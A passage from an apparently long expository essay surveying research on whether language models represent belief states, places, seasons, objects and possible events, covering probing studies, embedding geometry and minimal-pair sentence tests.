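One machine had three hidden states, so each belief state was a set of three probabilities that could be drawn as a point in a triangle. Together the points formed a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's final hidden states, which were lists of 64 numbers, to the triangle, and the map reproduced the fractal. It became more accurate as training went on, and a map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states so that they no longer matched the sequences, the fitted map put all the points in the middle of the triangle.

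Their second machine tested whether a model keeps information that doesn't help predict the next token. The machine produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it does help predict the third, so a model that has lost the first bit will predict the third less accurately. This machine has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token.

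The trained transformer distinguished them. The distances between its representations of the belief states closely followed the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed the differences in next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). However, the researchers could recover the belief states only from the hidden states of all the layers together, not from the final layer or any other single layer.

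These machines had three to five hidden states and produced only two or three tokens. Natural text describes far more situations than there are numbers in a language model's hidden state, so the model would have to compress its belief states drastically, and the experiments don't show which distinctions it would keep. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the transformers used the belief states to make their predictions, which is Harding's second condition for a representation. They mention that someone has set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicts the random-bit sequence perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. So the task didn't require the linear layout that training tended to produce.

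Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) went further in *Beliefs in Feedback* by intervening on a transformer's hidden states. They generated sequences from pairs of simple machines, called agents, that each responded to what the other had just produced. A transformer trained on the combined record represented its beliefs about each agent in a separate region of its hidden states, and linear probes recovered both sets of beliefs almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). They then replaced the transformer's belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. This moved its predictions about 98% of the way to what they should have been for the new belief. This is evidence that the transformer used the belief states, although the method did not work for every process they tried.

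Their mathematics also gives a reason for tracking things separately. A full belief state needs a probability for every combination of circumstances. Ten independent things that can each be in one of three states have 3¹⁰ combinations, which take 59,048 numbers to describe (one fewer than the number of combinations, since the probabilities add up to one). A predictor that keeps a separate distribution for each thing needs only 20 numbers, two for each thing. Similarly, a model that follows a customer, a bartender and a glass separately has much less to store than one that treats every arrangement of the three as a distinct situation. This is probably the closest the theory comes to showing that a compact predictor should represent objects.

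But Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any pair of interlocking sequences can be described as two agents responding to each other, even if two agents didn't produce it. They also found that a less detailed record of the sequences can disrupt the separation and require more numbers. Stories leave out most of what their characters do, so the saving in natural text may be smaller than in these experiments.

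### A perfect predictor without a belief state

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict these results. It defines a belief state as a list of numbers that is enough, without the earlier text, to generate the rest of the text with the right probabilities. It proves that a perfect next-token predictor need not have a belief state in its final hidden state.

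The proof uses a language with only two texts, ACA and BCB, which are equally likely. The second letter is always C, so a predictor can have the same final hidden state after A as after B and still predict the next letter perfectly. That state isn't a belief state, because it has lost the information about how the text ends. The predictor can still get the last letter right, because at the next step it processes the whole text again and can tell AC from BC. Training a model to predict several future tokens separately doesn't guarantee a belief state either. In the texts DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, the two letters after D match and the two after S differ, but each letter on its own is equally likely to be A or B in both cases, so the model can have the same state after D as after S.

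The two findings are compatible because Hu and colleagues' theorem concerns only the state from which the model makes its prediction, whereas Shai and colleagues looked at all the layers. In the random-bit experiment, the final layer did lack some of the distinctions, as the theorem allows. When a transformer processes a later token, it can use information from the lower layers at earlier tokens, so that information can remain there even after the final layer has dropped it. The theorem also shows only that such a predictor is possible, and trained transformers may keep more than they need. An older design, the recurrent network, carries a single state forward and can't access its earlier states. Shai and colleagues point out that, to predict as well as possible, it must keep everything relevant to the whole future in that state.

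In the hotel story, a transformer might therefore not compute the man's location when it reads "bar". It could compute it later, when the maid knocks, by attending to the earlier words. If a probe of the final hidden state at "bar" found no trace of his location, that would not show that the model lacked the information.

Hu and colleagues also studied a task in which training fails to produce a distinction that perfect prediction requires. A model reads a list of links that form several paths from one starting point, then the name of a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the route. Only the first step requires the model to know which path leads to the goal, because each later point has just one link onwards. Ordinary transformers quickly learned to follow the links but never learned to choose the right first step, so with five paths they succeeded at most one time in five.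 A transformer of this type can represent the solution, so the failure comes from the training. Once the model can follow the links, it has only the first step left to learn from, and the researchers prove that learning this step alone is at least as hard as a problem on which this kind of training is known to do poorly. Their own design, which also learns to predict backwards from the end of a text, solved all three versions of the task.

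### Can probabilities reveal what follows from what?

A predictor might also have to respect logical relations between sentences. If a man had two beers at the bar, he had a beer at the bar. The first sentence entails the second, and people seldom write "He had two beers at the bar. He had a beer at the bar." *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), by William Merrill and others, turns this observation into a theorem. It assumes Gricean speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who prefer sentences that give the listener new information and avoid long or complicated ones. Given a predictor with exactly the right probabilities for text by such speakers, someone can test whether sentence x entails sentence y by calculating

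E(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

where $ marks the end of a text. The first two terms compare adding y after x with stopping there. The other two subtract the same comparison for y after y. If x entails y, then y is as uninformative after x as it would be after itself, and the score is zero. "He had a headache" does add something to "He had two beers at the bar", so in that case the score should be higher.

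In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real language models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama, using standard collections of sentence pairs labelled by people. The scores distinguished entailed sentences from others better than chance, and models that predicted text better generally did better on the broad collections. But entailed sentences tended to get higher scores, rather than the lower scores expected.

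The researchers attributed the reversal to the assumption that speakers avoid redundancy. They searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences that followed logically from the five before them. After checking by hand, they found that these made up between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences, depending on the source. They estimated that Gricean speakers would produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000, but real writers repeat themselves to explain or to sum up. The original version of the test worked better for pairs that depended on "and" or "or".

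Merrill and colleagues conclude that the models have learned something about entailment, but part of the result may have a simpler explanation. An entailed sentence usually shares words or a topic with the one that entails it, and a model that favours related words would give it a high probability for that reason alone. The researchers checked that the models did better than a rule based on sentence length, but this doesn't rule out the effect of shared words. Even the original theorem does not show that the predictor itself represents entailment. The 2022 test also worked on n-gram models trained on artificial text from Gricean speakers, and nobody would say that a table of counts understands logic. Someone who has the probabilities and the formula can work out what entails what, but nothing in the table uses that information.

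In 2021 Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith studied what a system could learn from assertions, which are statements in a text or a computer program that two expressions have the same value. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* proves that assertions are enough to work out which expressions are equivalent if each expression always means the same thing. If an expression's value can change with the context, as it does for "the bar", then for some languages no program can do this in general. This doesn't conflict with the later theorem, because the proof covers only assertions, and a predictor also learns from which sentences occur together. The proof also doesn't rule out a system that is right most of the time.

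### Whose concepts would a predictor recover?

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, put concepts into the mathematics from the start. They assume that a set of hidden concepts, each with a limited number of possible values, generates both the text so far, x, and the next token. Their theorem is that, under certain conditions, the final hidden state f(x) of a model with perfect predictions is approximately

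f(x) ≈ A [log p(cᵢ | x)] + b

Each cᵢ is one combination of values for all the concepts, and the square brackets hold a list with an entry for every combination. A is a fixed table of numbers and b is a fixed list. After the barrister stands up, the entries would be the logarithms of 0.07 for the pub, 0.93 for the court and a very small number for the gym (it can't be zero, because log 0 is negative infinity). If the theorem applied to real models, it would help explain why simple linear probes can so often read properties off hidden states. Liu and colleagues report that experiments on simulated data and on several families of language models agreed with the theorem.

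The conditions are demanding. The model must predict perfectly, and its weights for the different tokens must be varied enough. Learning which token came next must not change the probabilities of the concepts too much. The text so far and the next token must together leave almost no doubt about the concepts. "He went to the bar" followed by "to" fails this last condition, since the bar could still be in a pub, a court or a gym. The simple formula does not hold in such cases, and the theorem adds a correction term.

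The table A may also discard a lot of information. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, and a linear map from a million independent numbers to a hidden state of a few thousand must lose some of that information. If two equally common combinations lead to the same probabilities for the next token, the table gives them the same weights, so the hidden state can't show which of the two is more likely. This fits Hu and colleagues' example, in which A and B both led to C.

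The proof does not require the concepts to be human ones. The theorem assumes that once the concepts are known, the text so far gives no further help in predicting the next token. But in "He went to the bar to have a", the last three words make a noun likely and a verb unlikely. For the assumption to hold, the "concepts" would have to include the fact that the text has just reached "to have a", which is a fact about the sentence rather than about bars or drinking.

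The hidden situations of a belief state raise the same problem. As Shai and colleagues note, infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate exactly the same sequences. Someone could describe the bar example with a pub, a court and a gym, or split the pub into two situations that always lead to the same text, and the predictions would be the same. The causal states avoid this ambiguity, but they depend only on what people go on to write. A writer who spells "colour" with a "u" will probably also spell "favourite" with one, so an accurate predictor has to distinguish this text from one that spells it "color", even if both describe the same man in the same bar. But it doesn't have to distinguish two drinks that taste different if writers mention them in exactly the same ways.

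## What text statistics reveal about places, objects and movement

Writers rarely mention two drinks in exactly the same ways. "Lager" probably appears near "cold" and "summer" more often than "stout" does, because of what the drinks are like and when people order them. If facts about drinks affect which words appear together, a record of co-occurrence contains some of those facts. Learning co-occurrence may therefore not rule out having concepts, though people who doubt that language models have concepts sometimes treat the two as alternatives.

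### Turning co-occurrence into coordinates

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Older programs such as word2vec give each word a single list, whatever sentence it appears in, and learn the lists entirely from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The lists are based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure Chambers and Jurafsky used for events. For two words i and j, PMI is log (P_ij / P_i P_j), where P_ij is the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j.

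Suppose that "bar" and "drink" each make up one word in 1,000. By chance, one in a million pairs of nearby words would be "bar" and "drink". If the real figure is four in a million, the ratio is 4 and the PMI, using logarithms to base 2, is 2. A PMI of zero means that two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and each extra point doubles that frequency. The following values are invented.

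| | bar | pub | drink | judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **bar** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **pub** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **drink** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **judge** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Factoring this table means finding a short list of numbers for each word, so that multiplying two words' lists entry by entry and adding the products gives their PMI. Two numbers per word are enough: (1, 1) for "bar", (2, 0) for "pub", (2, 0) for "drink" and (0, 2) for "judge". For "bar" and "judge", 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, as in the table. The first number looks like a measure of drinking and the second like a measure of law courts, although neither topic was an input to the calculation.

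With a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the table has 625 million entries, and lists of a thousand numbers can't reproduce them all. The best lists of that length keep the strongest patterns and lose the rest. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, review the proof by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg that word2vec is implicitly doing this: if the lists could be as long as necessary, its best solution would reproduce the PMI table. (Their own calculations use a close substitute for PMI that stays between −2 and 2, since PMI itself falls to minus infinity for words that never meet.)

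Factoring repairs one weakness of n-gram models. If "speakeasy" appears near "cocktail" and "barman", its list will resemble the one for "pub", and a program that uses the lists can apply what it has learned from sentences about pubs to speakeasies. But pair counts don't record what kind of thing a word refers to. In the small table, "pub" and "drink" have identical lists, although one is a place and the other is something people swallow. More words would separate them somewhat, but the method would still measure only which words occur together. The table also puts "bar" exactly halfway between "pub" and "judge", which is the wrong place for it in nearly every sentence.

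### A map of the world in the hidden states

Places make a good test of how much a language model gets from text, because anyone can check their coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 base models, recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from it. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the predictions had an R² of 0.91 on places left out of the probe's training. For buildings and other places within New York City, most of them obscure, the R² was 0.36. Probes also predicted the death years of historical figures (R² of 0.84) and the release dates of songs, films and books (0.89).

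The map could have come from the probe's training rather than from the model. If the hidden states recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could still learn where France is from its training examples and put every French town in the middle of it. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained more probes, each without the places in one country. They measured the error for a town as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the town's true location than the town itself. The error rose from 7% to 16% for places in the missing countries, compared with 50% for random guesses. The probe tended to get a missing country's direction right but not its exact position. The researchers considered this weak evidence that the model had learned the geography, since it might instead have stored a hierarchy of regions.

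Gurnee and Tegmark presented their findings as evidence against the idea that language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". But simple statistics also contain geographic information, because writers tend to mention nearby cities together. As they point out, earlier researchers had used co-occurrence counts to recover the rough relative positions of a few hundred well-known cities. One of the studies they cite, by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, recovered the layout of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*. But the correlations in the early work were fairly weak, so the more accurate map in Llama-2 might have needed more than co-occurrence.

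### Why the months form a circle

The hidden states that language models compute for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues trace this to a regularity in text. "January" occurs near "February" more often than near "July", and the same goes for any other month, its neighbour and the month half a year away. If only the gap between two months matters, then

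P_ij = P_i P_j C(gap between i and j)

where C is the same function for every pair. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount changes nothing. They checked it in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 places apart, and found that it held well. The excess over chance fell off roughly exponentially as the gap grew, with December next to January.

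The lists for the months must therefore give products that depend only on the gap. Numbering the months from 1 to 12 doesn't work, since January times February is 2 and November times December is 132. Points on a circle do work. If each month has an angle θ, 30 degrees further round than the month before, and the list (r cos θ, r sin θ), the product for months i and j is

r² (cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ) = r² cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

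Two months appear together in text most often when they are neighbours and least often when they are half a year apart, wherever they fall in the calendar. A cosine only approximates this pattern, so longer lists of numbers for each month add corrections. Karkada and colleagues prove that these corrections are waves that repeat two, three or more times a year, and that the faster waves are smaller. In three dimensions, the corrections bend the circle of months into a saddle, which the researchers call a "calendar Pringle".

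The same mathematics applies to sequences that don't wrap around. It predicts that historical years form an open curve, and they do, with small kinks at the two world wars, which have an unusual number of Wikipedia articles. It also predicts that the strongest patterns for American states vary slowly across the map. The proofs apply to simple word embeddings, but the researchers found the same shapes in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

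The theory also explains why linear probes work so well. A probe can add up a few slowly varying patterns to get a latitude or a date. Finding coordinates with a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned anything beyond which words occur together. But Karkada and colleagues tested years and 48 states, far fewer places than Gurnee and Tegmark's 40,000, so the detail of the Llama-2 map could still depend on more than word co-occurrence.

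Unlike simple word embeddings, language models can use context to separate a word's meanings, which matters for "bar". In the word embeddings, "May" is out of place in the circle of months because it is also a verb. The same happens in Gemma when the prompt is only "May". When "May" follows "The month of the year is", it moves towards its proper position from layer to layer.

### Deleting the months from one another's company

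Embeddings can still place the months on a circle in the right order without information about which months writers mention together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting each pair of months in the table of statistics to the frequency that chance would predict, so that January was no more closely linked to February than to July. They describe the change as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, though in practice they altered only the table. Embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word kept the circle, and their products came close to the erased values.

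The information came back through other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and for "beach" and "hurricane" it is the other way round. Karkada and colleagues give each seasonal word i a favourite time of year tᵢ and suppose that its probability varies with the time t:

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

Here g is a bump that is highest when t equals tᵢ. Averaging over the whole year gives

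P_ij = P_i P_j [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends only on how far apart the two favourite times are. The symmetry is no longer an assumption, because it follows from a latent variable, the time of year, which affects a great many words, much as the hidden situation does in the theory of optimal prediction. Erasing the links between months alters only 12 × 12 entries, and the researchers prove that the effect of this on the embeddings vanishes as the number of seasonal words grows. In a test with only the months and ten highly seasonal words, the circle still appeared. When they used the words "one" to "seventeen" instead, it didn't.

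The length of the lists matters too. Lists with as many numbers as there are words in the vocabulary would reproduce the altered table faithfully, with the erased links still missing. Shorter lists can't reproduce every entry, and the time of year accounts for so many entries that they preserve it even where the table contradicts it. This supports the practical reading of "must", since the limit on size makes the lists reflect the hidden cause, though only when that cause affects many words.

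A model could probably learn the link between "bar" and "drink" even if every sentence containing both words were removed from its training text. Both words would still appear near "beer", "barman" and "tipsy". A compact embedding could use these shared neighbours to connect them, whereas an n-gram table would give "drink" a count of zero after "the bar to have a".

A sceptic can fairly conclude that, given the pair counts, we should expect to find a circle or a map inside a language model. Someone more sympathetic can reply that the counts have that shape because the seasons affect what people do and write about, so a system that extracts the shape has learned something about the seasons. Both can be right. The structure comes from co-occurrence, and whether it amounts to a concept depends on what a system does with it.

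By that standard, a word embedding on its own has very little. Its list of numbers for "December" carries information about the time of year, but that information doesn't make swimming in the lake less likely in a story set at Christmas unless some other mechanism uses it. The embedding also has no information about particular people in a story. The lists for "went" and "stayed" summarize how writers use those words across millions of texts, so they don't contain anything about where this man is now.

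### One object under several descriptions

A concept should also support inferences across many wordings. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* with a reverse dictionary task. The model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite" or "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", and must supply the word "moon". They used base models, mainly LLaMA3-70B. Given one example of the task, the model produced the exact word for 80% of a large set of everyday objects. This rose to 89% with 24 examples.

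Definitions are common in training text, so the model may have remembered some of the answers. In a further experiment, Xu, Zhang and colleagues included the description they were going to ask about among the examples, but paired it with a false label, such as a capital letter or an unrelated word. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other objects, the model increasingly ignored the false label and gave the right word, whereas a program that only matched strings would have kept copying the label.

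The researchers then compared the model's hidden states for the descriptions with human judgements and with older word embeddings. For a standard set of word pairs, the correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.78 for the language model and 0.46 for FastText, a widely used set of embeddings. Many embeddings do badly on these pairs because the ratings distinguish things that are alike from things that merely go together. The identical lists for "pub" and "drink" do not make that distinction. Categories based on the hidden states matched people's choices for 91% of objects, compared with 78% for FastText. The hidden states also predicted human ratings of particular features, such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82.

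People also picked the odd one out from sets of three pictures. The hidden states predicted 52% of their choices, above the 33% expected from guessing but below the 68% ceiling set by how much people agree with each other. Colour and texture accounted for many of the errors. So next-word prediction produces structures that group objects by kind, and these structures match human judgements much better than embeddings built from pair counts do. But Xu, Zhang and colleagues caution that a model that can form these structures when given definitions may not use them when it generates ordinary text. For example, it could recognise a bar from a description and still complete the bar sentence from the words that usually follow.

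### Drinking with the mouth and going on foot

Actions seem harder to learn from text than objects. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared model ratings of about 4,442 words with human ratings from two existing collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on seven scales, including how pleasant, how large and how easy to imagine something is. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience something through each of six senses, including the sense of what is happening inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body. Drinking, for example, mainly involves the mouth and throat, while going somewhere mainly involves the feet and legs.

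The researchers gave four models nearly the same instructions as the human raters. They then tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Kind of scale | Number of scales | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or action | 7 | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
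| Senses | 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Actions | 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe how they move their bodies, or that knowledge of actions may depend more on having a body. But the gap varied between models. On the mouth-and-throat scale, GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people was 1.8 standard deviations below the human level, and GPT-4's was less than 0.3 below. On the scale for feet and legs, the shortfalls were 1.1 and 0.2. All four models are now several generations old.

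Part of GPT-4's advantage may come from its training on images, which GPT-3.5 did not have. The more closely a scale was related to vision in the human ratings, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this relation accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between scales. It accounted for 26% of the variation in the improvement of Gemini, which was also trained on images, over the text-only PaLM. The models in each pair also differ in ways the companies have not disclosed, so this is only an association, but general improvement alone would not explain why the gains were concentrated in the visual scales. The models in these comparisons were also finished assistants, unlike the base models in the reverse-dictionary study.

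### What agreement with human ratings can show

A low score does not show that a model lacks the information. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of how people experience words through their senses and actions. The correlation between how the model and people arranged words by these ratings rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but agreement about actions also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. Because the training supplied only numbers and no experience of tasting or walking, the model probably already had much of what it needed, in a form that its first ratings didn't bring out. Training on questions and answers instead of ratings helped much less, so the model may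 partly have learned how people use the rating scales.

The form of the question may also affect results in other studies. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people name properties of abstract concepts, and found a large and consistent gap between people and 21 language models. But it found features inside Gemma models related to the same kinds of experience. It also cites earlier work in which models came close to human ratings of emotion and the senses.

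In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny published a study of what people born blind know about the appearance of animals. According to Xu, Zhang and colleagues, such research shows that people born blind learn about appearance mainly by inference, and that their knowledge of colour differs markedly from that of sighted people. Someone who knows that a heron is a bird can infer that it has feathers, but not that it is grey. The hidden states in the reverse-dictionary study had a similar weakness, with the largest gaps in colour, followed by texture and shape.

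A model's poor knowledge of colour is a weak reason to deny that it has a concept of a heron, since a blind person can have that concept without seeing colour. But the comparison doesn't show that text is enough to form the concept. A blind person can hear a heron, touch its feathers and walk to the sandbar, and can connect what other people say to these experiences.

High agreement between a model's ratings and people's is limited evidence that the model uses concepts of objects and actions to predict words. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if the representations of text-only systems did not differ measurably from those of systems with senses, there would be little basis for claiming that the senses matter to the question. That is reasonable when the aim is to explain human judgements. But people can acquire concepts from patterns of word co-occurrence as well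 as from seeing and grasping things, as Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) note in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, so a model might match their ratings because both have drawn on the same patterns. Correctly rating "drink" for the mouth and throat also shows only that a model can answer a question about drinking. It doesn't guarantee that the model uses this knowledge to predict what the man in the bar will do.

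### Directions on a grid

Another test ties a few words to positions and checks whether related words fall into place. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick did this in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes it, they built small worlds out of text characters, in which the position of one special character illustrated a word such as "left" or "north". A grid for "northeast" might look like this:

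```
. . X
. . .
. . .
```

*Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-3 was shown examples for some compass directions, such as north, east and northeast, and tested on others, such as south, west and southwest. The model generalised to the new directions and to grids it had not seen.

The examples connect "north" and "east" to the grid but give no position for "southwest". To place it correctly, the model must already have learned that south is opposite north and that southwest lies between south and west. Text can supply these relations, and a few examples can then connect all the direction words to something outside the sentences, in this case the grid. GPT-3's training text may also have included many maps and grids, in which case the examples only indicated which familiar layout to use.

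Nothing moves in these grids. A model can represent how all the compass directions are related and still fail to track a man who walks two streets north and then one street back, because tracking him requires updating his position after each move.

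## Sentence tests that set word association against what can happen

The original sentence, "He went to the bar to have a", is a poor test of whether a model uses knowledge of places and actions. "Drink" is the word most closely associated with bars, and a drink is also something a man can have there. A model would give "drink" a high probability whether it relied only on word association or inferred what the man could do. To separate these explanations, researchers write sentences in which an associated word describes something impossible and an unassociated word describes something possible, and compare the probabilities that a model gives to the two words.

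### A box in a pen

The method has a forerunner in early work on machine translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) told a story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no program could make this choice except by a trick that would fail on the next example. When colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, he replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, and that even this would not be enough because people infer most of what they know. For example, someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than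 five.

The same paper also includes the sentences "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen", which are closer to the modern tests. A program that settles the meaning of "pen" by looking for related words nearby will find "inkstand" in both sentences and choose the writing tool each time, which is wrong for the second sentence. The two sentences contain the same words, so no method that ignores word order can tell them apart.

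Replying to an earlier version of the argument, Masterman (1959) noted that Bar-Hillel could clearly construct many more such sentences, and she proposed to extract their common features and deal with those. Modern systems have no trouble with the original sentence. The Universe of Discourse's *Language models imply world models* (2026), a blog post, describes giving it to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, which chose a playpen or animal pen, explaining that a box would not fit inside a writing pen. But Claude's training text presumably included Bar-Hillel's article, as the blogger points out, and the article contains both the answer and the reason for it, so this famous sentence is no longer much of a test.

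### A sweater full of leaves

*Symbol Grounding and Meaning* (Glenberg and Robertson, 2000) makes a similar argument against programs that derive meaning from word co-occurrence, including latent semantic analysis, a forerunner of word2vec. Latent semantic analysis gives each word a list of about 300 numbers and represents a sentence by the average of its words' lists. An average ignores word order, so the two inkstand sentences would get the same one. Participants read about situations they had probably never encountered. In one, Marissa has forgotten to take her pillow on a camping trip and makes a substitute by filling an old sweater. Leaves are a less obvious filling than clothes, but people rated them significantly more sensible than water.

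Glenberg and Robertson explain such judgements with affordances, the actions that an object makes possible for a particular body. A chair affords sitting for a person but not for an elephant. To understand "Jareb stood on the chair to change the light bulb", a reader works out which actions Jareb and the chair each make possible, then combines them as the grammar indicates. If Jareb is a pet fish, the actions don't combine and the sentence makes no sense. Glenberg and Robertson concluded that systems whose symbols have no connection to perception or action cannot, even in principle, capture the meaning of new situations.

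That claim has not predicted behaviour well. In 2022, Jones and others gave the same sentences to three neural language models, according to *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025). Two of them, BERT and RoBERTa, did not consistently give the possible but odd endings a higher probability than the impossible ones. GPT-3 did so on average, although its probabilities did not fully account for people's ratings. Jones and others didn't report how often GPT-3 ranked an individual pair correctly, so the average could hide many failures. Glenberg and Robertson had also balanced the possible and impossible words for how closely they were related to the context, so association could neither help nor mislead a model.

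### The teacher and the laptop

In 2023 Carina Kauf and others compared sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" with their reversals, such as "The laptop bought the teacher". Both versions contain the same words, so neither the topic nor the frequency of the words favours one over the other. Language models distinguished possible events from impossible ones well. They did worse when both events were possible but one was less likely, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

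The good result is weaker evidence of a concept of buying than it looks, because "the teacher bought the" must be far more common in text than "the laptop bought the", so even an n-gram model might rank this pair correctly. The poor result is also open to question. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) suggest in *Shades of Zero* that the likelihood of the social events in these sentences depends heavily on context. A boy who is good at chess might well tutor his nanny, and without more context it is hard to say how much less probable the sentence should be.

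Another limitation, noted by Michaelov and colleagues, is that the better sentence in this study and others like it always described a typical event. A model could therefore succeed by recognising what usually happens, even if it couldn't tell whether something unusual was possible.

### The brake and the explorer

Michaelov and colleagues separated word association from what can happen by using five endings for each sentence, which they took from an earlier study of human readers. One sentence begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", and its typical ending is "doctor". "Patient" and "guest" both describe unusual but possible events, and only "patient" is related to the topic. "Medication" and "stamp" are impossible endings because only a living thing can discover a cure, though "medication" is related to the topic.

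Each comparison used 154 English sentence pairs. The researchers say they tested 35 base models, but their table of English scores lists 40. They counted a model as correct when it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%. The table labels each of the five conditions with its ending of the cure sentence.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | Range for all models |
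|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% | 95–100% |
| doctor | medication | 98% | 86–98% |
| patient | stamp | 97% | 87–99% |
| patient | medication | 79% | 69–79% |
| guest | stamp | 79% | 68–85% |
| guest | medication | 31% | 17–43% |

In the bottom row, every model did worse than guessing. For example, the models tended to give "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer". The 57 Mandarin pairs changed the verb instead. The hardest comparison paired the Mandarin equivalent of "The student hung the math problem", which is possible, with that of "The student baffled the math problem", which is impossible. Models scored between 22% and 50% on this comparison.

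The models showed some sensitivity to possibility in English. Association gives much less help when both words are related to the topic, like "patient" and "medication", or both are unrelated to it, like "guest" and "stamp". The models still chose the possible sentence about three times in four with these pairs, so something other than association was helping them, though association had more influence when the two conflicted. The Mandarin evidence is weaker, since the models scored only 47% to 69% when both words were unrelated to the topic.

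Michaelov and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to be correct when the possible word was common and less likely when the impossible word was common. This held after they controlled for how related each word was to its context and how plausible people found each event. They call frequency a possible confound and recommend studying it further. Some failures may therefore have occurred because the possible word was rare and the impossible one was common.

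### Larger models and longer training

Michaelov and colleagues tested whether the problem goes away in larger models, using the ten Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion weights, at twenty points in their training. On the comparison between "doctor" and "medication", the smallest model ended at 61% and the largest at 92%. On the comparison between "guest" and "medication", the same two models ended at 30% and 29%. Learning to predict text made the largest model worse on this second comparison, where it had scored 46% before any training, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

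Other families of models gave mixed results, though none reached 50%. Scores rose slightly with size among the Llama 3 models, from 28% to 31%, but the larger mGPT model scored 30%, down from 37% for the smaller one. The Gemma model with 7 billion weights scored 41%, and its slightly larger successor, Gemma 2 9B, scored 17%, the lowest of all. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models trained on more data rely increasingly on related words, and that the problem may get worse. The largest model they tested had only 14 billion weights, so it is unknown whether the trend continues in the largest models.

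The theory of optimal prediction helps to explain why training doesn't remove the error. Suppose that after "The car was given a parking ticket by the", the right probabilities are two in a million for "explorer" and one in a million for "brake", and that a model has them the wrong way round. These figures are invented, but both words must be very rare in this position. The expected loss rises by

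2 × 10⁻⁶ × log 2 − 1 × 10⁻⁶ × log 2 ≈ 0.0000007

In the earlier example, ignoring the barrister raised the loss by 0.006, more than 8,000 times the increase here. A model can therefore be an excellent predictor and still rank such endings badly, since correcting the ranking would barely lower its training loss.

This partly excuses the failures, but it also counts against the idea that the models use concepts to predict words. A model that based its probabilities on who or what could issue a parking ticket would give "explorer" a higher probability than "brake", even without training on that sentence. The failures suggest that the models don't set their probabilities this way, at least for rare words. Their hidden states could still distinguish what can happen from what can't, and Michael Lepori and others have looked for that distinction there using the same sentences.

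### People expect associated words too

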